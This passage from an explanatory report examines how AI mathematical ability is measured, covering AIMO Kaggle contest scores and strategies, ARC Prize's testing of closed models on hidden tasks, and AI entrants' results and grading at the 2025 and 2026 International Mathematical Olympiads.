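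Speed mattered because five hours for 50 problems leaves six minutes for each. NVIDIA reports that storing the model's numbers at lower precision made it 1.5 times as fast. Using a small add-on to draft the next few words for the main model to check gave another speedup of 1.8 times.

The top five teams scored as follows:

| Final place | Private score | Public score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 33 |
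| 2 | 31 | 34 |
| 3 | 30 | 28 |
| 4 | 29 | 25 |
| 5 | 29 | 25 |

The first- and second-place teams would have swapped places on the public leaderboard. NVIDIA takes its higher private score as a sign that the team avoided overfitting, but a difference of one problem is too small to support that. Four of the five teams did better on the private set, so its problems may have been slightly easier. The top five were also selected by private score, which favours teams that were lucky on that set.

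These scores show what open models could do on modest hardware, not the limits of AI at the time. OpenAI's closed o3-preview, with far more computing power, did much better on problems from the same contest.

The third contest raised the difficulty to IMO level and gave entrants a much faster processor, so they could use larger models. It also widened the range of answers. The organizers again set a target of 47 out of 50 and offered $1,589,248 for reaching it, according to a December 2025 post in the forum thread *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund*. The leading public score was 38 by then.

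The 46 that people often quote as this contest's result is a top leaderboard score, not the final private result. Nitarach marks it as a leaderboard score when listing it beside the winning scores of 29 and 34 from the earlier contests. The difference matters because the ranking changed a lot when the private scores came out. In the talk *Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify*, Nakago (2026), a member of a highly ranked team from the company Sakana AI, reports that nobody reached 47.

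Most teams, like Nitarach, took a vote among the answers from parallel attempts. The choice of model mattered far more than refinements to this method. With eight attempts per problem, gpt-oss-120b averaged 39.3 in Nitarach's runs, while the smaller gpt-oss-20b averaged 31.0. Giving the smaller model 32 attempts lowered its score to 26, because each attempt then had less time. Nitarach also tried different instructions, such as telling the model to start by writing code. That version scored 41 on its first run, but 38 and 34 in two repeats.

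The developers of Nemotron-Cascade-2-30B-A3B had reported gold-medal performance on the 2025 IMO. In the AIMO organizers' tests, however, the model did worse than gpt-oss-120b on both hidden problem sets, with either one attempt per problem or 100. This does not refute the developers' result, which came from a different test under different conditions, but that result would have been a poor guide to choosing a model for this contest.

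AIMO also awarded a MathCorpus Prize and a ProofPilot Prize in 2026. NII's *Fields Model Day with AIMO Winners and Organisers* (2026) names Yi-Chia Chen of Waseda University as the winner of both.

### Why risky entries did well

Nakago argues that the third contest rewarded entries with unpredictable scores. Programs received the problems one at a time in a random order, so they had to set the time for each problem before receiving the rest. The cautious strategy is to divide the time evenly. A riskier one is to spend little time on hard problems and rely on one of the first few answers being right, which lowers the average score but makes both very good and very bad runs more common.

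Since only the top places win money, the gamble can be worthwhile. Suppose a cautious program averages 40 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and a risky one averages 38 with a standard deviation of 3. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the cautious program reaches 45 about once in 2,300 runs, and the risky one about once in 100. If 200 teams submit the risky program, about two should reach 45, and they will probably finish ahead of the cautious team even though the cautious program is better on average. Nakago gives a similar example in which four out of 200 risky entries reach 45.

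Nitarach's 21 submissions of one unchanged program followed the same logic on the public leaderboard, and the paper compares them to lottery tickets.

In the discussion of the second contest, a forum member suggested running each entry several times and averaging the scores. Rute objected that this would not stop people from gambling. A program makes random choices as it generates text, but its author can fix the random number generator's starting point so that the choices come out much the same every time. Repeated runs would then give the same lucky or unlucky answers. Averaging would still give a fairer result for entrants who did not do this.

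Nakago would instead show programs all the problems at the start, so they could divide their time more easily. Nakago also suggests letting programs submit several answers, each with a confidence level. That would reduce the effect of a single unlucky choice, but it would make the scoring harder to understand, and entrants might use the extra answers to extract information about the hidden problems from the public leaderboard.

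### What a correct number leaves out

Marking only the final answer is cheap, fast and objective, but it rewards guessing. Blind guesses are not the main concern, because a program guessing at random among 1,000 possible answers would get an average of 0.05 problems right out of 50. The wider range of answers in the third contest made that average 100 times smaller.

An informed guess is much more likely to succeed than a blind one. A program asked for the sum of the first 30 odd numbers can compute the first few sums (1, 4, 9 and 16), recognize them as squares, and answer 900. It gets full credit without explaining why the pattern should continue, which would be most of the solution in a proof contest. Guessing also carries no penalty, since a wrong answer scores the same as no answer.

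The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, an adviser to AIMO, accepted part of this criticism in the forum discussion. He would happily give no marks for an unproved answer to a question that asks for a proof. But with AIMO's problems, "even getting the right answer is supposed to be hard", so he thought a correct number was worth something. The airline example shows that this defence works better for some problems than for others.

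The triangle problem contains a less obvious shortcut. The angle bisector theorem gives CX = 108 × 126/(108 + 39), or about 92.57. Multiplying this by CA gives 11,664, which is exactly 108², the square of BC. The circle therefore touches the line BC at B, which simplifies the rest of the calculation. A model that assumed this without checking would still reach 751. With most other side lengths, the circle would cross the line and the assumption would give a wrong answer.

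Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues use this problem in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) to show how they test for such weaknesses. They write the solution steps as a program, so they can change the side lengths and calculate the new answer automatically. They report that such variants can systematically mislead strong models, including GPT 5.2 and versions of Qwen and Gemini. Entrants in their competition receive a problem that a model has answered correctly and must predict from the model's internal workings whether it will also get most of the variants right. The final test uses 30 unpublished problems from the AIMO organizers.

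Variants can expose a shortcut that depends on particular numbers, but they don't replace a proof, because a model that guessed a correct general formula would pass all of them.

### Choosing between candidate answers

The lack of proofs also makes it harder for a program to recognize its own correct answers. The AIMO organizers measured how many of the 50 problems in the third contest's private set gpt-oss-120b solved at least once in 20 attempts, a figure known as pass@20. It was about 45.5, with a 95% confidence interval of 43 to 48. With 100 attempts, it was about 49. Nitarach's program, which used the same model, averaged 39.3 on the public set. The two sets contain different problems, so the gap is not exact, but the model evidently produced many correct answers that the vote did not select.

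More votes help only if the correct answer is the most common one. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a problem 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. With hundreds of attempts, the wrong answer will almost certainly win the vote, so the chance of success falls from 30% with a single attempt to nearly zero.

Nakago calls such problems "easy to guess, hard to verify". Factoring a large number is the opposite, because anyone can check a proposed answer by multiplying. For olympiad problems, Nakago recommends having a model compare several complete solutions instead of counting answers or judging each solution alone. The NVIDIA team had proposed such a method after the second contest, and some entrants in the third had their models combine earlier attempts into new ones.

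A high pass@20 therefore overstates the score a program could achieve in the contest. Matching it would require picking out the right answer each time without the answer key, which is a large part of the task.

### The proof contest of June 2026

In June 2026, AIMO launched a smaller contest in which experts mark complete proofs. AIMO Prize (2026) announced that the contest would use six IMO-style problems and invited people to discuss the models' solutions online. Experts marking proofs give little or no credit for a correct number without an argument, but they can give some for a partial proof that never reaches an answer.

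Entrants must start from a base model in one of three families: OLMo, SmolLM or Apertus. These models are "fully open", meaning that their developers publish the training data and code as well as the parameters. Outsiders can therefore search the training data for problems that resemble those in the test, which they usually cannot do with an ordinary open-weight model. The restriction also excludes gpt-oss-120b and most other strong open-weight models, so the results will be better evidence of what entrants can do with these three families than of what the best open systems can do.

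*The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) cites several earlier evaluations in which language models did significantly worse at writing proofs than at producing final answers. The best systems have improved greatly since then. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that an NVIDIA system officially took part in the 2026 IMO and scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. AIMO's grand prize requires gold-medal performance, but the model must also be publicly shared and enter a competition that AIMO has approved.

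The NVIDIA result is also some evidence of how far automatic marking could replace the experts. The system's two automatic checkers both gave its proofs a total of about 32 points, two more than the official graders did. An error of that size would not matter much in a rough comparison, but with the gold cutoff at 29, it could have raised a score just below the cutoff to gold.

Mathematicians need time to read each proof and may disagree about partial credit, whereas a computer can mark whole-number answers instantly. The organizers can therefore mark far fewer solutions when experts do the marking, and a test of six problems is much less precise than one of 50.

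## Closed models on hidden tasks

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not hand over their strongest models, so an organizer cannot run them in isolation like the entries in a Kaggle code competition. To test one, an organizer must either send the tasks to the developer's servers or have the developer install the model on a sealed machine that the organizer trusts. A sealed machine would protect the tasks better, but the organizer would need a way to check that it is sealed, and the developer would have to risk losing control of a copy of a very valuable model. In the tests described here, organizers sent the tasks to the developers' servers.

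ARC Prize's semi-private tasks are a compromise that allows closed models to be tested on hidden tasks. The foundation introduced them in June 2024 along with a second leaderboard, which allows internet access and more computing than the Kaggle contest (ARC Prize, *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub*, 2024). To check the new tasks, the foundation ran older systems on them (ARC Prize, *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*). The program that won the 2020 contest scored 17%, close to its score of about 20% on the private set, compared with 39% on the public tasks. GPT-4o scored 5% on the semi-private tasks and 9% on the public ones. The public tasks are easier, so these gaps don't prove that anyone had overfitted to the public tasks.

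### ARC Prize's test of o3-preview

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested an unreleased OpenAI model, now known as o3-preview, and presented the results at an OpenAI launch event. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), OpenAI chose the two compute levels, with the model making six attempts at each task at the lower level and 1,024 at the higher.

| | 6 samples | 1,024 samples |
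|---|---|---|
| Score on 100 semi-private tasks | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Score on 400 public tasks | 82.8% | 91.5% |
| Tokens per semi-private task | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Time per semi-private task | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Estimated cost per semi-private task | $26 | $4,560 |

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 had scored 14% when ARC Prize first checked the semi-private tasks, so even the lower score was far above general-purpose models' scores in mid-2024. The system averaged about 56,000 tokens per sample at both levels, so the extra computing went to more attempts rather than longer ones. ARC Prize could only speculate about how the system turned those attempts into an answer.

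The costs are estimates, because o3-preview never had a retail price. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), a paper on the foundation's second set of puzzles, put them at $200 and $20,000 a task. ARC Prize later switched to the price of o3-pro, another OpenAI model, which gives the lower figures in the table. The ranking accepted only runs that cost less than $10,000, so the smaller run qualified at $2,680, its cost at o3-pro's price. At $200 a task, it would have cost about $20,000. People had solved the same kind of task for ARC Prize at a cost of about $5 each.

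OpenAI also disclosed that it had trained the model on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 puzzles. This was allowed because those puzzles are meant for training. But ARC Prize had no version of the model without that training to compare it with, so it could not tell how much of the score came from practice on the format.

The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 did much worse. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% on the semi-private tasks at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. OpenAI confirmed that this was a different model. It had less computing available during the test, could also take in images, and had additional training for chat and other products. OpenAI had also not trained it directly on ARC puzzles. Because so much changed at once, nobody outside the company can say which changes lowered the score, but the December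 result was a poor forecast of what customers would get.

In the same tests, one score depended heavily on how missing answers were counted. At its high reasoning setting, the released o3 often timed out and returned answers to only 37 of the 100 tasks. It got 82% of those right, but counting the missing answers as wrong would lower its score to about 30%. ARC Prize found that the answers that arrived early were more often correct, and that the missing tasks tended to be ones that weaker settings also failed. It left the result off the ranking, whereas a company running its own test could have truthfully reported the 82%.

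### AIMO's test of o3-preview

The AIMO organizers tested o3-preview in March 2025 on the 50 hidden problems used for the public leaderboard of their second contest. Programs from more than 2,000 teams had already attempted these problems, but only on Kaggle's isolated machines, so the text had stayed secret. Using this set also kept OpenAI from seeing the 50 private problems that decided the prizes.

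The organizers compared the model with the contest entries in several ways. All the scores below are for the same 50 problems:

| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Top two Kaggle entries, on the contest's hardware | 33 and 34 |
| The same two entries, on eight H100 processors | 35 each |
| o3-preview, lowest compute | 43 |
| o3-preview, higher compute | 46 |
| o3-preview, highest compute | 47 |
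| Best entries of all teams, pooled | 47 |

The lowest setting cost just under $1 a problem, so the whole run cost less than $50. Counting o3-preview's second-ranked answers raises its score from 47 to 50, but the contest accepts only one answer per problem, so 47 is the right figure to compare with the Kaggle scores. The system found a correct answer to every problem but ranked it second on the three it missed.

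On Kaggle, the top two entries had run on four L4 processors with 96 gigabytes of memory in total. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes and are much faster, but with the upgrade one entry solved just two more problems and the other only one more. This suggests that hardware alone did not account for o3-preview's lead. The rerun probably understates what open models could have done, though, because both teams had designed their programs for the smaller machine. NVIDIA's entry used a model with 14 billion parameters. Better processors let that model reason for longer but did not make it more capable. A team that had planned for eight H100s could have chosen a much larger model.

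OpenAI did not disclose what hardware o3-preview ran on, so nobody can say what a fair match would look like. The price per problem doesn't settle this, because a company can charge more or less than it spends on computing.

The pooled score requires even more careful interpretation, because the organizers counted a problem as solved if any team's best entry got it right. This resembles pass@2000, since it doesn't require selecting one of the 2,000 answers, whereas o3-preview had to rank one answer first.

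The answer format makes the pooled score especially generous. If 2,000 programs had guessed at random among the 1,000 possible answers, the chance that at least one would hit the right answer to a given problem is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86.

A pool of 2,000 entries guessing at random would get about 43 of the 50 problems right. The real entries did not guess at random, but many used the same few open-weight models and so probably repeated each other's mistakes, which makes them weaker as a pool than 2,000 independent attempts. Even so, some of their 47 combined correct answers may have been lucky, and the tie with o3-preview is not evidence that any open system was close to it. The scores of 35 are a better guide to the gap in March 2025, despite the doubts about hardware.

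### ARC Prize's current testing policy

ARC Prize now publishes a policy for testing closed models. Each developer must agree to zero data retention, so its servers must not keep the hidden tasks. The developer must also earn more than $10 million a month. ARC Prize reasons that a company with many paying customers is under pressure to build models that work well in general, not just on a benchmark. Under the policy, developers should not expect repeated tests to guide them in tuning a model.

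ARC Prize runs the tests with software it has published. It gives models no web search, because a search query could leak a hidden task online. It declares any other tools it allows. Missing answers count as wrong, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. If a company submits a model before releasing it, ARC Prize publishes the scores within 30 days of the release, and no sponsor can delay them further.

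That last rule matters because AI companies help fund the tests. In 2025, five of them donated to ARC-AGI-3 on the condition that they accept the standard testing policy, according to ARC Prize. The foundation discloses its donors, and staff or board members with a personal interest in a company stay out of decisions about it. A panel of academics reviews the policy but not every result. If a submission breaks the rules, for example by targeting the hidden tasks, ARC Prize can remove the scores and ban whoever submitted it from future tests.

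ARC Prize's policy sets a maximum of $10,000 for each run on the semi-private tasks, but it has published runs that cost more. It published 12 runs of GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games, covering six levels of reasoning effort in each of two harnesses. These runs cost from about $17,000 to almost $50,000 each.

ARC Prize also tests each configuration only once, which makes odd results hard to interpret. In the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning effort set to "none" but only 17.5% at "low". The difference could reflect how the model plays, or one of the runs could have been unusually lucky or unlucky. A second run would help distinguish the two, but it would expose the games again and cost tens of thousands of dollars.

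To detect leaks, ARC Prize compares scores on public and semi-private tasks over time. Developers can train on the public tasks, so models should score higher on them. If that gap shrinks, the semi-private tasks may have leaked too. But the gap also shrinks when models can solve almost everything. In ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 all score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, which leaves almost no room for a gap.

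For ARC-AGI-3, it is unclear which set should produce the higher scores. The testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones, but the foundation's paper describes the hidden games as harder. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on the public games, which fits the paper better. Until ARC Prize resolves the contradiction, comparing scores on the two sets can hardly reveal a leak. Its other defence, releasing a new set of tasks roughly every year, seems more dependable because it works even if no one notices a leak.

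### What the organizer has to take on trust

ARC Prize runs the test itself, so it controls the questions, the prompt, the tools and the scoring. It also keeps the correct answers, and a company cannot quietly drop a disappointing score once the test is complete. These safeguards are a substantial advantage over a developer's own announcement, but they do not cover what happens on the developer's servers.

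ARC Prize cannot independently verify that a company has deleted the tasks. Sculley and colleagues point out that an organizer has to trust the company not to change its policy later, and everyone who handles the data to follow the policy without error. Keeping the answers secret gives limited protection for ARC puzzles, because anyone who had kept the grids could solve each one in a few minutes.

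In June 2026 ARC Prize declined to test Claude Fable 5 on its hidden tasks for this reason, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in deeplearning.ai's newsletter The Batch. Anthropic had begun to keep the model's prompts and outputs for 30 days, a measure that *Behold Mythos!* attributes to the company's efforts against malicious use. ARC Prize has since published verified scores for the model on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, so it evidently found acceptable terms. The refusal suggests that ARC Prize takes its policy seriously, because it left the ranking without a leading model when interest was greatest.

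The same release raised the question of which model had answered. Anthropic's safety filters screened every prompt to Fable 5 and could pass flagged ones to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The company's own coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log but not in the answer itself. Testers who used the programming interface received a refusal unless they had chosen to let the weaker model answer. These switches were documented, but an organizer would have little chance of noticing if a company silently served a different model or gave the organizer's account more computing power than ordinary customers get. Organizers can partly check for this by repeating the test on an ordinary account after release, and ARC Prize's tests of o3 in April 2025 had much the same effect.

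Companies can also influence test conditions openly. For example, OpenAI objected to the harness used to test GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, where the model scored low. In OpenAI's test on the public games, preserving the model's reasoning and condensing long conversations raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the higher score with 30.2% for Anthropic's Opus 5, although that score came from ARC Prize's test on hidden games.

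Chollet replied that a harness built for the benchmark was not allowed, but that general settings available to every customer were acceptable. He conceded that different settings for different companies could create "a potential parity issue", which he thought tolerable if ARC Prize reported the settings and costs clearly. ARC Prize now reports results from both kinds of harness. This is probably fairer to the models, but it gives readers two scores, and companies have an obvious reason to quote the higher one.

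A company's release schedule can also limit the test. According to *Claude Opus 5* (2026), ARC Prize had time to run that model on ARC-AGI-3 at only one level of reasoning effort.

A closed model's training is the hardest thing to check. OpenAI volunteered that it had trained o3-preview on ARC's public puzzles, and without that disclosure ARC Prize could at most have guessed. Such guesses can be hard to make, as with Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, when the previous record was 7.8%. ARC Prize credited the model's stronger logical reasoning. But Anthropic developed it after the game format became public, so it could have trained on similar games without seeing a hidden one. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes this as plausible, though Anthropic has not explained the gain.

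Some evidence comes from Witness, a private set of puzzle games that Guanghan Ning maintains. Opus 5 roughly tied with Fable 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 on these games, and its improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 worked out a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on similar games. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, replied that one weak result could be an isolated lapse, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had made broader gains, though much smaller ones than its ARC-AGI-3 score suggested.

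## AI entrants at the International Mathematical Olympiad

AI companies began testing their systems on IMO problems before the organizers had clear rules for AI entrants. Students sit two sessions of four and a half hours, each with three problems, and can earn up to seven points per proof.

In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 systems together solved four problems and scored 28 points, one short of the gold-medal cutoff. However, their conditions were much easier than the students'. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, and the systems then took two to three days (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*).

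### The two scores of 35 in 2025

At the 2025 contest in Australia, Google and OpenAI both reported scores of 35 points, just enough for gold. Their systems read the problems and wrote proofs in ordinary language. Each solved the first five problems completely and scored zero on the sixth.

IMO coordinators, who also mark the students' work, graded Google's proofs. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score and said the graders had found the solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow". According to the newsletter The Sizzle, OpenAI had three former medallists grade its proofs and had reportedly declined to join the official process.

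According to Luong and Lockhart's announcement, the IMO confirmed Google's answers but did not check the system or how Google ran it. Readers therefore have to trust Google that its model kept to the time limit. They also have to trust OpenAI's statement, quoted in *google and openai get 2025 imo gold*, that its model had two 4.5-hour sessions and no tools or internet. To prepare its model, Google gave it a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general tips on the IMO, while OpenAI said that its model was not specialized for the contest.

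The mathematician Terence Tao warned against simply comparing AI systems' Olympiad results with each other or with students' results when the AI teams had chosen their own test methods.

### What the official mark scheme adds

Evan Chen, a coordinator in both 2024 and 2025, describes the marking in *IMO 2024 and 2025* (2025). The coordinators for each problem solve it themselves, then write a scheme that assigns points to specific partial results. They and the leaders of the national teams read the students' scripts, then meet to agree on each mark. One problem in 2024 asked how a snail could cross a grid of hidden monsters. Its scheme gave one point each for the main ideas in the easier and harder cases. Most scripts received 0, 1 or 7 points.

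These marking decisions are hard to reproduce from outside. On the third problem in 2025, some students gave an example that was right except for one value, and the marking scheme did not cover this. Any good mathematician would spot the mistake, but would not know how many points the coordinators took off for it. Chen says the scheme that year was harsh, and team leaders sometimes needed convincing that it was so strict.

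*A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* is sceptical of companies' claims about verification because their representatives went around the closing party with laptops, asking coordinators to assess proofs on the spot. Ordinary marking involves a confidential scheme and discussion among several coordinators, so a quick opinion from one of them is not equivalent. An attendee's blog post, *IMO 2025* (2025), went further and called claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best". That is hard to accept in Google's case, since Dolinar publicly confirmed its result, though the coordinator says there were no formal agreements on how AI companies would take part.

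The scores were probably right. Both companies published their proofs, and a commenter on the coordinator's post who checked three of the problems expected full marks for both. A secret marking scheme also matters much less when no proof earns partial credit, and neither company received any that year.

### The dispute over the announcements

OpenAI announced its result on Saturday, July 19, the day of the closing ceremony, and Google followed on Monday. The software developer Simon Willison collected both companies' explanations. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said Google had waited because the IMO's board wanted independent experts to verify the results and the students to be recognized first. Noam Brown of OpenAI said a board member had asked the company only to wait until after the award ceremony, which it did. Both accounts could be true if the organizers made different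 requests of companies inside and outside the official process.

People at the contest mainly complained that AI had taken attention away from the students. But the timing of the announcements also affected the quality of the evidence. A company that wants to publish within hours almost has to find its own markers, and once one company has published, its competitors have a reason to hurry too.

The July 2025 committee minutes of the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, record a discussion of AI companies that had been invited to compete on site after talks about sponsorship. One member cited the "immense backlash" at the IMO as a warning.

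### Conditions for AI entrants in 2026

The 2026 contest, held in Shanghai, followed a more regular procedure. According to AFP, companies received the problems only after the students took the exam and had to submit their solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu (RedNote), a Chinese social media company, said that the rules prohibited human intervention and that entrants sent their solutions to the IMO organizers for grading. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, NVIDIA's report on its own entry, gives the time limit as 4.5 hours for each day's three problems and says that official IMO graders marked every proof.

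Information about these conditions comes mainly from the companies. In late November, the recent items on the IMO's news page (2026) contained no rules for AI entrants. The companies also seem to have run their own systems, so the ban on human help depended on their honesty. There is also a small risk of leakage. Giving companies the problems after the exam protects the students, but people soon discuss IMO problems online, and a system with internet access could find solutions there. NVIDIA says its system had no internet access.

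Three companies announced gold-level scores:

- RedNote's dots-note-3.0 scored 42 out of 42, as Richard Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*.
- Huawei's Celia also scored 42.
- NVIDIA's system scored 30, with a gold cutoff of 29.

Only seven of the 666 students got full marks. The AI entrants worked differently from students, who have only pen, paper and drawing instruments. RedNote's system used Python, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *AI首次拿下IMO官方满分金牌* (2026). It generated several proofs, looked for gaps in them, revised them and repeated the process. *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌* (钟, 2026) reports that Huawei entered at the IMO's invitation with an agent built for the competition, which could use outside tools for algebra and geometric drawing.

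It is also easy to credit the wrong model with a score. RedNote's lab released dots3-note Preview in August, and some coverage gave it the perfect score. In *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026), van Weelie points out that the score belongs to a separate branch of that model, running in a harness the lab built for itself. The published version is therefore not the system that competed.

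### How NVIDIA's system reached 30 points

NVIDIA published far more detail than usual about its system. The system used three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model: the general release and two versions with extra training on proofs. The system used no tools.

For each problem, the system first wrote 384 attempts using eight different sets of instructions, such as to look for counterexamples or to break the proof into smaller results. Each of the two specially trained versions then judged every attempt eight times. A proof passed only if it was judged complete and correct all 16 times. If none passed, the system wrote 192 revisions based on up to 16 of the best attempts and the criticisms of them. It could go through up to eight such rounds. At the end, all three versions marked the remaining candidates from 0 to 7, and the system submitted the one with the highest average.

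The table compares NVIDIA's results with the combined marks of the six students on the UK team, which come from the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026). GPU-hours are the total running time of all the graphics processors, in hours.

| Problem | NVIDIA's points (of 7) | GPU-hours until the submitted proof | GPU-hours in all | UK team's points (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 12 | 459 | 42 |
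| 2 | 7 | 479 | 670 | 19 |
| 3 | 1 | 241 | 1,388 | 8 |
| 4 | 7 | 43 | 487 | 42 |
| 5 | 7 | 77 | 534 | 41 |
| 6 | 1 | 613 | 1,246 | 11 |

The system had generated about 707 million tokens and used 1,464 GPU-hours by the time it had found all six submitted proofs. The searches kept running, and the totals reached 2.31 billion tokens and about 4,800 GPU-hours, an average of more than 500 GPUs over the nine hours of the contest. An entry in the third AIMO contest had one GPU for five hours, so NVIDIA used nearly a thousand times as many GPU-hours on six problems as an AIMO entrant could use on 50. The IMO's time limit doesn't cap compute, because a company with more GPUs can try more proofs at once.

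NVIDIA's system had settled on its proofs for all six problems within 100 minutes. It spent more than two further hours on Problems 3 and 6 but did not improve those two proofs.

Those two problems also explain why the system estimated its score at about 32 points when the official score was 30. The checking models had not passed either proof unanimously, but they gave the two together about four points, while the official graders gave one point each. After the contest, NVIDIA had a jury of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic mark the proofs, and it also scored those two too high. NVIDIA concludes that models share a blind spot when they check proofs. If so, adding more models to the jury may not help much.

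The same concern applies to NVIDIA's tests of its checkers on practice problems. The 16-judgment rule passed 25 proofs, and the jury of outside models found 23 of them fully correct. Another had a trivial flaw, and the last depended on a false claim about symmetry, which a counterexample disproved. This low error rate may be an underestimate, because the jury may have missed mistakes of the kind it missed at the IMO. The rule also rejected about 81% of the proofs that the jury considered correct. NVIDIA accepted this because a rejected proof stays in the pool for revision, while a wrongly accepted one ends the search.

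NVIDIA's gold medal depended on partial credit. Its four complete solutions were worth 28 points, which was a silver score in 2026, so it needed at least one of the two single points it received for partial solutions. An outside panel without the mark scheme could easily have given 0 or 2 for the same pages. The same uncertainty applies to a later attempt at Problem 6. NVIDIA let the search continue after the deadline, and after almost eight and a half hours the system produced a better attempt. Independent mathematicians gave it 4 out of 7 without the official mark scheme, and NVIDIA rightly does not count those points.

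The standard for gold also varies from year to year. In *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (2026), Myers quotes the rule that at most half the contestants should normally receive medals, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of about 1:2:3, so the boundaries depend on how well the students do. NVIDIA's 30 points would have earned silver in 2025, when gold required 35. The score needed to win a prize for gold-medal performance, such as AIMO's grand prize, varies in the same way.

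### Perfect scores from outside the contest

After the 2026 problems became public, Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave them to systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported that each had scored 42 points, according to AFP.

The coding-tool company Cline ran a more careful test of eight models, described in *deepseek wins imo gold on 12 cents*. The graders had a rubric and reference solutions, and did not know which model had written each proof. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42 points, and a cheap DeepSeek model scored 30. Cline gave the models no browsing tool, told them not to use the internet and checked the records of each run.

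These results make it quite likely that generally available models could solve the whole 2026 paper soon after the contest. They are weaker evidence for any particular score, because the testers chose which models to run, how often to run them and which results to publish, and had no access to the IMO's coordination process. The DeepSeek model's 30 points match NVIDIA's official 30, but a slightly stricter grader could have put the DeepSeek model below gold.

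### Whether an entrant could hide a poor result

The IMO publishes every student's mark on every problem, including zeros. The coordinator who criticized the 2025 arrangements noted that AI companies, by contrast, did not have to disclose their marks. Little appears to have changed in 2026. The IMO's recent news items mention OpenAI's offer of free ChatGPT Pro subscriptions for gold medallists but do not list AI entrants or their scores. The companies announced their own results.

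A company could apparently have entered, done badly and said nothing, though there is no evidence that any did. Without a list of entrants, three announced golds could be three out of three or three out of ten, which would suggest very different levels of reliability. Official marking prevented companies from inflating the scores they announced, but it did little to stop them from withholding poor ones. Publishing the names of entrants before the exam would be an easy remedy.

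### Did the 2025 contest teach anything?

The research organization Epoch AI argued in *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the two gold-level scores showed little about progress. Its argument depends on the difficulty of that year's problems. Evan Chen rates olympiad problems on a scale from 5 for the easiest to 50 for "brutal" ones. He rated the first five problems of 2025 at 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, and the sixth at 50. Since 2000, only one other IMO had five or more problems rated 25 or below.

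AI systems had already solved problems in the lower range. Google's Deep Think had solved one rated 30 from that year's US olympiad, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was publicly available before the contest, solved the problem rated 25 in an independent test that allowed it several attempts. The AI systems' success on the first five problems therefore didn't show that they could solve harder problems than before, and their failure on the sixth ruled out only extremely fast progress.

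That problem is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025-by-2025 grid so that every row and column has exactly one uncovered square. The answer is 2,112, but most people would guess 4,048, the number needed if the uncovered squares lie along a diagonal. Only six of the 630 students got full marks on it. Chen, who had coordinated the third problem, agreed that the gap in difficulty was unusually large and wanted to see how models would do on problems of intermediate difficulty.

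Epoch AI found some evidence of reliability in the results, because the companies had only one submission per problem and all five proofs were free of logical gaps, even though no computer can automatically check a proof written in ordinary language. The proofs also showed a difficulty with spatial reasoning that the scores alone would not have revealed. The first problem involves covering a triangle of points with lines. A person can see that removing a line along one side leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind, but both models needed paragraphs of algebra to establish this.

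The argument is persuasive for 2025, but it rests on one unlucky set of problems. The difficulty of the 2026 problems was better spread out. The UK team dropped a single point on Problems 1, 4 and 5 combined, got a little under half the marks on Problem 2, and did badly on Problems 3 and 6. Six strong students are a small sample, but NVIDIA's system had trouble with the same problems and finished clearly below the two systems that scored 42.

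RedNote's and Huawei's scores are also more informative than the 2025 scores of 35, because they include points from two problems that most of the UK team failed to solve. Problem 3 involved a game in which one player cuts up pieces of wood. According to a Chinese olympiad medallist quoted by 机器之心, people usually turn it into a question about connected networks, but RedNote's system found a compact proof by induction. This is some evidence of the originality that Epoch AI found lacking a year earlier, though it comes from enthusiastic coverage of one proof.

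In 2026, two official entrants and several public models reached the maximum score, so the contest can no longer show which of them is best or how much harder a problem they could solve. With only six problems, the contest could also have another unlucky selection like the one in 2025.

### Olympiads in AI and programming

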